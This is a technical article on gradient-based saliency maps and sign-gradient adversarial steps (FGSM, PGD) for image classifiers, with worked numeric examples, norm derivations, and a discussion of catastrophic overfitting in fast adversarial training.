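# Sign-of-gradient and raw-gradient saliency maps in explanation and detection

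## Input gradients and the maps made from them

A saliency map is a picture with the same height and width as a neural network's input image. The brightness of each pixel shows how much that pixel matters to the network's output. The simplest saliency maps come from the input gradient g, the vector of partial derivatives of one chosen number in the network, such as its score for the class "dog", with respect to every input value. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which the chosen number moves when that input value rises slightly, and the size gives how fast it moves. Methods that use the raw gradient keep both. Others keep only the sign map, sign(g). *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) describes the sign function as turning every entry into +1, −1 or 0.

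Gradient saliency for deep image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* ranked an image's pixels by the size of the class score's derivative. They credited a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues (2010). The use of the gradient's sign came a year later, from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the gradient g of the loss (the number that training drives down, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability) and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This step, ε·sign(g), is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

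### How backpropagation gives the gradient in one pass

An input gradient consists of the derivatives of a network's loss with respect to the pixels of an image, computed with the weights held fixed. Training instead holds the images fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the weights.

Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. Finding them by nudging one input value at a time and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one for each input value. In backpropagation, the network first runs forward and stores its intermediate values. The algorithm then starts at the chosen number, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back layer by layer, multiplying by each layer's local derivatives following the chain rule. At a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise,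 the derivative passes back unchanged if the unit was active and becomes zero if it was not.

A network small enough to do by hand has four pixels, one ReLU unit and one score s:

u = 0.3x₁ − 0.15x₂ + 0.04x₃ + 0.01x₄, and s = 2·max(0, u).

For the image x = (0.5, 0.2, 0, 1), the forward pass gives u = 0.13 and s = 0.26. The unit is active, so the derivative of s with respect to u is 2, and multiplying by the four weights gives

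g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02).

Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.006, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.003. The arithmetic would be the same if the four numbers were the gradient of a loss instead of a score.

These predictions are exact because the miniature network is linear wherever its unit is active. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel, and extended the idea to deep networks, which are roughly linear close enough to any one image. That approximation may hold only very near the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and plotted the derivatives at one pixel along the way. The derivatives swung sharply, although the model classified every image on the path correctly. The gradient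 can also vanish at a pixel that matters. If u fell below zero, all four derivatives above would be zero, even though a large enough rise in the first pixel would switch the unit back on. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, give this local flatness as the reason a feature can change a prediction substantially and still get a gradient near zero.

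### Loss, probability and class score

A classifier offers several numbers to differentiate. Its last layer produces one unbounded score, or logit, z for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

The usual loss for an image with label c is then L = −log p_c.

For a fixed label, the gradients of the loss and of the probability carry the same information. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, write out the relation for an input value x:

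∂L/∂x = −(1/p_c) · ∂p_c/∂x.

The factor −1/p_c is negative and the same for every pixel. If the running example g is the gradient of a probability that equals 0.5, the gradient of the loss is −2g, or (−1.2, 0.6, −0.16, −0.04). Its sign map is (−1, +1, −1, −1), the reverse of g's (+1, −1, +1, +1). The magnitudes double, which makes no visible difference once a program rescales the map for display. This relationship holds only when the probability and the loss are for the same label. When a classifier is wrong, the losses for the true and predicted labels are different functions, and their gradients are generally not scalar multiples of each other.

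Logits do not behave so neatly, because a class's probability depends on all of them. With two classes the derivative of the first probability is

∂p₁/∂x = p₁p₂ · (∂z₁/∂x − ∂z₂/∂x).

If brightening a pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival at a rate of 0.9, the first logit rises but its probability falls, so the sign maps computed from the logit and the probability disagree at that pixel. Lerma and Lucas also point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients drastically without changing any of the probabilities or the classifier's behavior. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on an image network. The change strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not affect those computed from the probabilities.

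Lerma and Lucas generally favour differentiating probabilities rather than logits, but they concede that the gradients of probabilities tend to vanish when the network is very sure of its answer. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for synthesising images typical of a class because an optimiser can raise a probability simply by pushing the other classes down. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient maps differ markedly between the two choices, and that logits located the relevant region better. Two maps of the same image made by the same nominal method may therefore differ only because one was computed from logits and the other from probabilities.

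### One gradient, several maps

The table applies the common definitions to the running example.

| Map | Value at pixel i | Result for g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed map | gᵢ | (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Sign map | sign(gᵢ) | (+1, −1, +1, +1) |
| Absolute map | gᵢ without its sign | (0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Squared map | gᵢ² | (0.36, 0.09, 0.0064, 0.0004) |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ·gᵢ, with x = (0.5, 0.2, 0, 1) | (0.3, −0.06, 0, 0.02) |

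The signed map displays the raw gradient, usually with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) note in *A matter of attitude* that on a single grey scale, pixels with zero gradient appear at medium brightness and look moderately important. They suggest using two maps instead: a positive map, here (0.6, 0, 0.08, 0.02), and a negative map, here (0, 0.3, 0, 0).

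Simonyan and colleagues published absolute maps. For colour images, they gave each pixel one number, the largest absolute derivative across its red, green and blue channels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the saliency map in this form, with brightness proportional to the size of the gradient. Researchers disagree about whether dropping the sign helps or harms an explanation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) left absolute maps out of its comparison because they hide negative evidence.

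Squaring keeps the pixels in the same order as in the absolute map but exaggerates the contrast. The first pixel's value is 30 times the fourth's in the absolute map and 900 times in the squared one. Smilkov and colleagues observed that, even without squaring, a few pixels have gradients far above the average and can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. The sign map discards magnitude, so the first and fourth pixels both get +1.

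Gradient times input instead measures how much each pixel contributes to the current score. In the running example, its entries add up to the score, 0.26, but Sarpong and Commey point out that this works only when the function is linear. It also assigns zero to any pixel whose value is 0, so the third pixel disappears from the map even though its gradient is four times the fourth pixel's. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

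The literature uses "signed gradient" and "saliency map" inconsistently. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) uses "signed gradient" to mean sign(g), as opposed to the raw gradient. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of medical images, uses it to mean the raw gradient, with both sign and magnitude kept. Sarpong and Commey give two formulas for a "saliency map", one with the absolute value and one without.

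*Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) uses "signed saliency map" more strictly, for a map that records only signs that do not depend on the sizes of the inputs. In one example, the score's derivative at the centre cell is 1 − x₂, which is −1 when x₂ = 2. If x₂ is known only to be positive, the derivative could have either sign, so the map has a question mark in that cell. An ordinary sign map has −1 there, and would have +1 if x₂ were 0.5.

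### Moving, explaining and flagging

Papers use the input gradient to change an input, to explain a prediction, or to flag an input as suspect. There is no reason to expect one form of the gradient to be best for all three.

Moving an input means changing it to raise the loss as much as possible within a limit on the size of the change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual ways to measure that size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, and the max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest absolute value. For the running example, these are 1.00, about 0.68 and 0.6. A sign step with ε = 0.1 on the same four pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4, an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and a max norm of 0.1.

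A max-norm budget limits the change in each input value to at most ε. Under this limit, the sign step is optimal if the loss is linear. Huang and colleagues use this kind of distance limit to define an adversarial example precisely, as an input that lies within a set distance of a correctly classified original and that a person, but not the network, would give the same label as the original.

Adversarial training trains a model on such inputs. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes an inner step that looks for permitted changes that raise the loss and an outer step that adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. The inner step usually uses the projected gradient method (PGD), which takes a series of small sign steps and clips the result back into the budget after each one. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained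 with single sign steps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on inputs perturbed in the same way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robust accuracy, the share of perturbed inputs that a model still classifies correctly, is 100% minus this error rate.

Explaining a prediction requires ranking pixels, and the sign map in the running example can't rank them because all four entries have size 1. Gradient sizes carry usable information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues turned maps of absolute gradient values into object outlines and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network, trained without bounding boxes, had a 46.4% error, compared with 29.9% for the fully supervised winner.

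When researchers have no outlines to check a map against, they often use deletion and insertion scores. Deletion removes pixels in order of claimed importance and measures how quickly the probability of the class falls. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order and measures how quickly the probability rises. Both tests are imperfect because a "removed" pixel must still have some value, and Llorente and colleagues observe that this value continues to affect the network's computations.

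Goodfellow and colleagues gave a small example in which the signs of a gradient are effective at changing a model's output but poor at explaining it. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and printed its weights beside the signs of those weights. With ε = 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, a step along the signs raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. No other change of at most ε per pixel does more damage to this model. Yet they judged that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern of signs with 3s and 7s. This is their own visual judgment of one simple model, so it settles little about deep networks.

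Flagging means deciding whether to treat an input as suspect because it may be adversarial or out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD input is of a kind the model was not trained on, such as a holiday photograph given to a chest X-ray classifier. A detector gives each input a score, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive case (such as an OOD input) scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

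A detector can use any quantity that differs between suspect and normal inputs, even one that gives neither the steepest direction nor a readable picture. Two images with gradients g and g/100 have the same sign map, so a detector that uses only sign maps will miss suspect inputs that differ from normal ones only in the overall size of their gradients. The signs may be enough if the difference is in the pattern of positive and negative pixels.

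## Why the sign gives the steepest step under a per-pixel limit

The case for the sign step begins with the loss close to a single image. For a small enough change δ, the loss is nearly a linear function of the change:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Dδ_D.

Here g is the input gradient of the loss and D is the number of input values. Local linearity means that each input value adds its own term to the loss, so changing one pixel does not alter how much changing another affects the loss.

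The other premise is the max-norm budget, under which each value's allowance of ε does not depend on what happens elsewhere in the image. Since neither the terms nor the limits interact, finding the best change to the whole image splits into D separate problems with one unknown each. When gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = +ε. When gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. In both cases the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. The size of the derivative determines how much the move is worth but has no bearing on how far to go, because even a pixel with a tiny derivative adds something, and moving it takes nothing away from the others. The loss-maximising direction is therefore sign(g), and the full step gains

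g · (ε·sign(g)) = ε(|g₁| + … + |g_D|) = ε·‖g‖₁,

which is ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses the same identity for training methods that update a network's weights by the signs of their gradients.

*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) notes that if some gᵢ is exactly zero, any permitted change to that pixel does equally well. Setting sign(0) = 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged, is a convention. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) give a geometric version of the argument in *Adversarial flows*. The permitted changes fill a hypercube around the image, a linear function on a hypercube reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of the gradient determine which corner.

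In the running example with ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the gain is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.100. The miniature network is linear along this step, so its output rises from 0.26 to exactly 0.36. The fourth pixel already has the value 1, so a program that keeps pixels between 0 and 1 would leave it there and gain 0.098. Moving a pixel the wrong way reduces the gain by 2ε|gᵢ|, which is 0.12 for the first pixel and only 0.004 for the fourth. Errors in the signs of very small derivatives therefore reduce the gain only slightly.

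### The raw gradient under the same limit

A step along the raw gradient keeps the proportions between pixels. The longest such step within the limit is g/6, or about (0.1, −0.05, 0.013, 0.003), and it gains 0.076. Only the first pixel changes by the full amount allowed, and keeping the other three below the limit has no benefit.

The raw-gradient step gains more than the sign step if both have the same straight-line length (ℓ2 norm), which is 0.2 for the sign step. A raw-gradient step of that length is about (0.178, −0.089, 0.024, 0.006) and gains 0.135, but its first entry is almost twice the per-pixel limit of 0.1. Clipping that entry to 0.1 reduces the gain to 0.089.

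*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* recommends this scaled and clipped step in place of the sign step. It argues that the gradient is the direction of fastest increase in ordinary Euclidean space, so taking signs turns each step away from the best direction. For a linear loss, this objection fails once the step can use the full per-pixel limit. No permitted change in the example can gain more than 0.100, regardless of the number of steps. The raw direction can do better only where the loss curves, or where the aim is something other than raising this model's loss, such as finding changes that also mislead a second model.

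Multiplying the raw gradient by a larger number before clipping brings more pixels to the limit, so the clipped step gets closer to the sign step. With a factor of 5, even the fourth pixel of the example reaches 0.1, and the two steps are identical.

### Other limits and the family that joins them

The raw gradient is the right answer to a different problem, in which the pixels share one allowance. Suppose the limit is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The predicted gain is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between the gradient and the change:

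g · δ = ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ.

The gain is largest when the change has the full length ε and points along g, so the best step is ε·g/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ε·‖g‖₂.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes must add up to at most ε. Each unit of change uses the same amount of this allowance at every pixel, so the best plan is to change only the pixel whose derivative is largest in absolute value. The gain is then ε times that absolute derivative. If two pixels tie for the largest, any split between them gives the same gain. If the chosen pixel reaches pure black or white before changing by ε, the rest of the allowance should go to the pixel with the next largest absolute derivative.

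Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, match each of these limits to a known minimisation method. The ℓ2 limit gives ordinary gradient descent, the max-norm limit gives sign gradient descent, and the ℓ1 limit gives coordinate descent, which changes one variable at a time.

A single formula covers all of them. The p-norm of a change is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_D|^p)^(1/p),

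and letting p grow without limit gives the max norm. For p above 1, at the best step it cannot pay to shift a little of the allowance from one pixel to another. The ratio of |gᵢ| to the marginal cost of moving pixel i, which is proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1), must therefore be the same everywhere. It follows that |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the result to fit the limit gives the closed form that Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, obtained:

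δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

To first order, the most that a change with p-norm ε can add to the loss is ε·‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient of the loss. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, so ‖g‖_q is the largest value of g·v over all vectors v with a p-norm of at most 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the result for the loss as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

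| Limit (each with ε = 0.1) | Exponent on the size of gᵢ | Best step for g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.08, 0.02) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm (p = ∞) | 0 | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100, 0.100) | 0.100 |
| p = 3 | 1/2 | (0.089, −0.063, 0.033, 0.016) | 0.075 |
| ℓ2 (p = 2) | 1 | (0.089, −0.044, 0.012, 0.003) | 0.068 |
| ℓ1 (p = 1) | grows without limit | (0.100, 0, 0, 0) | 0.060 |

The gains cannot be used to rank the norms, because ε = 0.1 permits far more change under the max norm than under the ℓ1 norm. The steps are more informative. For every p, each pixel that moves does so in the direction of its own derivative's sign, and the norm determines only how far it moves. The exponent on the derivative's size falls to zero only for the max norm, so that size then has no effect on the distance.

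Lyu and colleagues did not consider the max norm the best of the ℓp norms, and they concentrated on p = 2 in their experiments. Training a model on sign-step images is approximately the same as adding ε·‖g‖₁ to its loss. They called this penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions in input space alike. Two gradients of equal length can get different penalties depending on how they line up with the pixel axes. For example, (1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 1, while (0.71, 0.71) has one of 1.41. The objection is mathematically fair, but this dependence on the pixel axes follows from limiting each pixel separately.

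### How far the signs turn the gradient

The angle between a gradient and its sign map follows from the same sums. If no entry of g is zero, sign(g) has length √D, and

cos(g, sign g) = (g · sign(g)) / (‖g‖₂ · √D) = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂).

In the running example, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is 1.00 / (2 × 0.676), or 0.74, so the angle is about 42°. The cosine also equals the gain from the sign step divided by the gain from a raw-gradient step of the same length, here 0.100/0.135. It reaches 1 only if all gradient entries have the same absolute value. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* gives a two-pixel example in which the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and the angle is 33.7°.

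The cosine between the sign step and the gradient falls when a few entries of g are much larger than the rest, but high dimension does not lower it by itself. If the entries behave like independent draws from a zero-mean Gaussian, their average absolute value is √(2/π) times their root-mean-square value, so the cosine stays near 0.80 as the number of pixels grows. Suppose instead that 1% of the entries have equal size and the rest are almost, but not exactly, zero. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 0.01·D times the common size and ‖g‖₂ about 0.1·√D times it, so the cosine is about 0.1, an angle of 84°. Nearly all the movement in the sign step is then in pixels that hardly affect the loss. If the near-zero entries were exactly zero, the sign step would leave their pixels unchanged and point in the same direction as the gradient.

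Even a cosine of 0.1 is much larger than a random step would typically give. If every pixel moves by ε up or down at random, the expected gain under the linear approximation is zero, with a standard deviation of ε·‖g‖₂. The gain from the sign step is that standard deviation multiplied by √D times the cosine. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this multiplier is about 310 with Gaussian-like gradients and about 39 in the concentrated case, where the cosine is 0.1.

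Work on training methods uses the square of this cosine, ‖g‖₁²/(D·‖g‖₂²), to measure how evenly a gradient spreads over its entries. Balles and colleagues call it density and give its range as 1/D to 1. They took the measure from *signSGD* (2018), which tracked it while a ResNet-20 network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and found the gradients dense throughout. Those gradients were with respect to the weights, so they provide little evidence about input gradients. Smilkov and colleagues saw a few pixels with far above average gradients in their saliency maps, which suggests that input gradients can be much more concentrated.

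### The linearity argument of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that even a linear model is vulnerable, whereas earlier hypotheses had blamed extreme nonlinearity in deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, a sign step of size ε changes its output by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, however large the image is, but the effect on the output grows with n because the small changes all push the output in the same direction.

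The sign step is exact for a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s. The model's loss depends only on a linear score and always rises as that score moves toward the wrong class, so the change that moves the score furthest in that direction raises the loss most, for any ε. The sign step is not exact in the same way with several classes, because a single change usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once. Lyu and colleagues point out a similar difficulty in linear regression, where finding the worst change means maximising a convex function.

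Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that a step computed from a linear approximation should also damage deep networks, because ReLU units and similar designs behave very linearly to make training easier. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, the sign step gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. In the same test, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, had an error rate of 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training later lowered that error rate. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1, after preprocessing that gave the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

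These figures measure small, undefended models and are now of historical interest. The success of a step that takes so little computation does not justify the original conclusion that the networks were close to linear, because a step can greatly raise the loss even if the loss isn't linear along it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path to a sign-step image crosses many of a network's linear regions.

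The predicted growth with image size was also too fast. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that the typical size of a network's initial weights falls as 1/√D, where D is the number of inputs. The effect of a sign step on the output then grows as √D, so doubling an image's height and width doubles the effect rather than quadrupling it, as the original argument implied. They proved this for a wide class of networks at the start of training. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

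### The choice of the max norm

The derivation above shows that the sign step is best under the max norm, but it does not justify measuring changes by that norm. If the limit is meant to capture changes a person would not notice, then the justification for the sign step depends on how accurately the limit reflects what people notice.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the per-pixel limit by the precision of digital images. Many images store each value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not respond to a change that is below this precision at every pixel, and limiting the change at every pixel means limiting its max norm. Their example on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used ε = 0.007, which in that network's number format was the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. This argument does not cover the 0.25 they used on MNIST, which is about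 64 of the 255 levels. There they reasoned that each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether the max norm describes human perception of image changes. If it did, the threshold for noticing a change to a given photograph would be the same for every pattern of change. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to gradually strengthen a change until it was just noticeable. On the cat, the median threshold was 35 levels out of 255 for a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, but 12 levels for a square of 101 by 101.

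Another pair of patterns is evidence against every p-norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. Both patterns altered 288 red values by equal amounts, so at equal strength they have the same p-norm for any p. But people noticed the change at a median of 37 levels when the altered values lay around the cat's eyes and at 62 when they were scattered at random. The 3-norm fitted the data best among the measures tried, but did not fit well. Under that norm, as the table shows, the best step would change each value in proportion to the square root of its derivative's size, keeping the derivative's sign.

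In their study, participants noticed a sign-step pattern on the panda image when the absolute changes added up to a median of 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels for each of the image's 268,203 values. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives the same amount, ε = 4/255, as the max-norm budget for ImageNet models in RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. The standard budget is therefore close to the threshold of visibility for at least one well-known photograph. However, the participants could flip back to the original at any time, and someone who saw only the altered image would probably notice less.

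The usual defense of the max norm is that it only has to mark out a region in which every change is harmless. It does not have to measure perception, and many harmless changes may lie outside the region. A slight rotation, for example, is almost invisible yet large in any p-norm (*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, 2022). The defense holds for very small ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer could detect. They also declined to say which distance is best, because none matches human judgment perfectly.

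The reply weakens for larger budgets. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) shows pairs of changes with equal max norms, only one of which alters the true label. Any budget large enough to allow one change also allows the other, so a classifier whose prediction stays the same throughout that budget must misclassify some images.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the max norm differently, arguing that the choice of norm affects the overall size of the effect less than it seems. They argue that a fair comparison should let the allowance grow with the number of pixels, D, as ε·D^(1/p), so that a typical pixel changes by a similar amount under each norm. If the gradient entries are also of broadly similar size, the achievable gain then grows with D at the same rate for every p. In the running example, the adjusted ℓ2 allowance is 0.2, which gives the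 gain of 0.135 found earlier, compared with 0.100 for the sign step. This supports using the max norm to measure how vulnerable a model is, but it doesn't show that every pixel should change by the same amount, as it does in the sign step.

The signs of the best step depend less on how visibility is measured than the sizes do. If people are more sensitive to changes around an animal's eyes, each pixel can have its own limit εᵢ. The best step is then εᵢ·sign(gᵢ), with the same signs as before. The signs can change if visibility depends on how neighbouring pixels move together. Suppose the visibility of a change to two neighbours is δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₁δ₂, so that moving both in the same direction is more visible than moving them in opposite directions. With derivatives of 0.6 and 0.1, the best direction is proportional to (0.55, −0.20). The second pixel moves against its own derivative because this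 loses little and allows a larger move at the first pixel for the same visibility.

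## How well sign steps find the largest loss

If the loss is linear throughout the budget, no permitted change raises it more than the sign step. A real network's loss is curved, so another change within the same budget may raise it further, and researchers can rarely say by how much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

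The usual test is PGD, often with dozens of small steps and several random starting points. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, compared PGD with an exact solver on an MNIST network small enough for the solver to handle. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, the network classified 97.53% of images correctly under PGD and 96.8% under the worst possible changes, so PGD missed a damaging change on fewer than 1% of images. The solver was not practical for networks that take larger images. Robust accuracy for those networks is therefore measured against PGD, and the true figure may be lower.

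### Curvature and the length of the step

A closer approximation to the loss adds a term for curvature:

L(x + ε·s) ≈ L(x) + ε·‖g‖₁ + ½ε²·sᵀHs, where s = sign(g).

H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the derivative at pixel i changes as the value of pixel j changes, and sᵀHs is the sum of sᵢsⱼHᵢⱼ over all pairs. The gradient term is a sum of D numbers. The curvature term is a sum of D² numbers, about 23 billion for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and many of them may cancel but need not.

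The length of the step limits how large the sum can get. If λ is the largest absolute curvature in any direction, then sᵀHs is at most λ·‖s‖₂², which is λD. The gradient term is at most ε√D·‖g‖₂. With λ and ‖g‖₂ held fixed, the curvature term can therefore grow in proportion to the number of pixels, while the gradient term can grow only with its square root. On CIFAR-10, whose colour images measure 32 by 32 pixels, a sign step with ε = 8/255 changes no value by more than 0.031, but these small changes add up to a straight-line length of 1.74.

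Curvature is harmless to the sign step, and may even add to its gain, as long as the same corner of the budget stays the best one. The trouble starts when it favours another corner. Suppose that changing two pixels alters the loss by

0.6δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂.

The gradient at the image is (0.6, 0.1), so the sign step with ε = 0.1 is (0.1, 0.1). The gradient term raises the loss by 0.07 and curvature lowers it by 0.02, for a total increase of 0.05. At the corner (0.1, −0.1), the gradient term adds only 0.05, but curvature adds another 0.02, and the total of 0.07 is the largest increase any permitted change achieves. The second pixel's derivative, 0.1 − 2δ₁, turns negative once the first pixel has moved by more than 0.05. A single step uses only the derivative at the image, so it does not account for this reversal. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, and with sign steps of 0.02 it reaches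 (0.1, −0.1) on the eleventh step.

In a ReLU network, each logit is linear within each region, so its second derivatives there are zero. The loss is nonlinear because of the softmax and the kinks where units switch on or off. A formula based on second derivatives does not capture the kinks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in experiments that ReLU networks follow the same pattern: among changes with the same max norm, the linear approximation is better for those with a smaller ℓ2 norm.

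### Gradients that stop agreeing

The loss is linear inside the budget only if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, which is the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over many images. A value of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are nearly unrelated.

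They tracked this number while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single sign steps of ε = 8/255. For roughly the first 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the average loss that PGD reached was never more than 1.05 times the loss after one sign step. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the sign step jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Damaging changes still existed for every test image, but the sign step no longer found most of them, so testing with sign steps alone would have wrongly shown a large improvement.

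Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting and observed it on training images too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion credit Tramèr and colleagues (2017) with observing earlier that the sign-step and PGD directions can differ in this way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained with ε = 10/255. One filter had become a type of edge detector known to amplify fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other three. Small random changes to an image then switched on many of its ReLU units, which altered the gradient. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

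There is also evidence that the loss of alignment causes the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign, a penalty that grows as alignment falls, to the training loss. With it, training on single sign steps did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, nor in further runs at 24/255 and 32/255. The penalty also narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between single-step training and training with ten-step PGD. It made training about three times slower than with plain sign steps, because it requires differentiating through the gradient.

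In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested networks that had never had adversarial training. They followed a path of rising loss on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the cosine between gradients at successive steps was typically about 0.9. These steps were short, so the figure covers only a small part of the budget. However, the gradients remained correlated even when a single step was as long as a typical whole budget.

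### Why a random start delays the failure

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues proposed starting each sign step from a random point in the budget and clipping the result. They suggested that this works because training then covers the whole budget, whereas a sign step from the unchanged image reaches only the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD during training and moving every result to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step PGD, so points inside the budget were unnecessary and the benefit came from taking several steps to find a good corner.

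Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the change. If the start is uniformly random and the sign step has size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

The table sets this length beside the robust accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Starting point | Step size α | Root-mean-square change per pixel | Robust accuracy after training |
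|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

Training failed in both rows with a full-length change, including the one with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then removed the randomness and shortened the sign step to 7/255. With training stopped early if a collapse began, the shortened step gave a robust accuracy of 45.35% and the random start gave 45.60%. The full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. Shortening the step from 8/255 to 7/255 reduces its squared length, and therefore the bound on the curvature term, by 23%.

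A shorter step allows a larger budget, but only up to a limit. The random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start also delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

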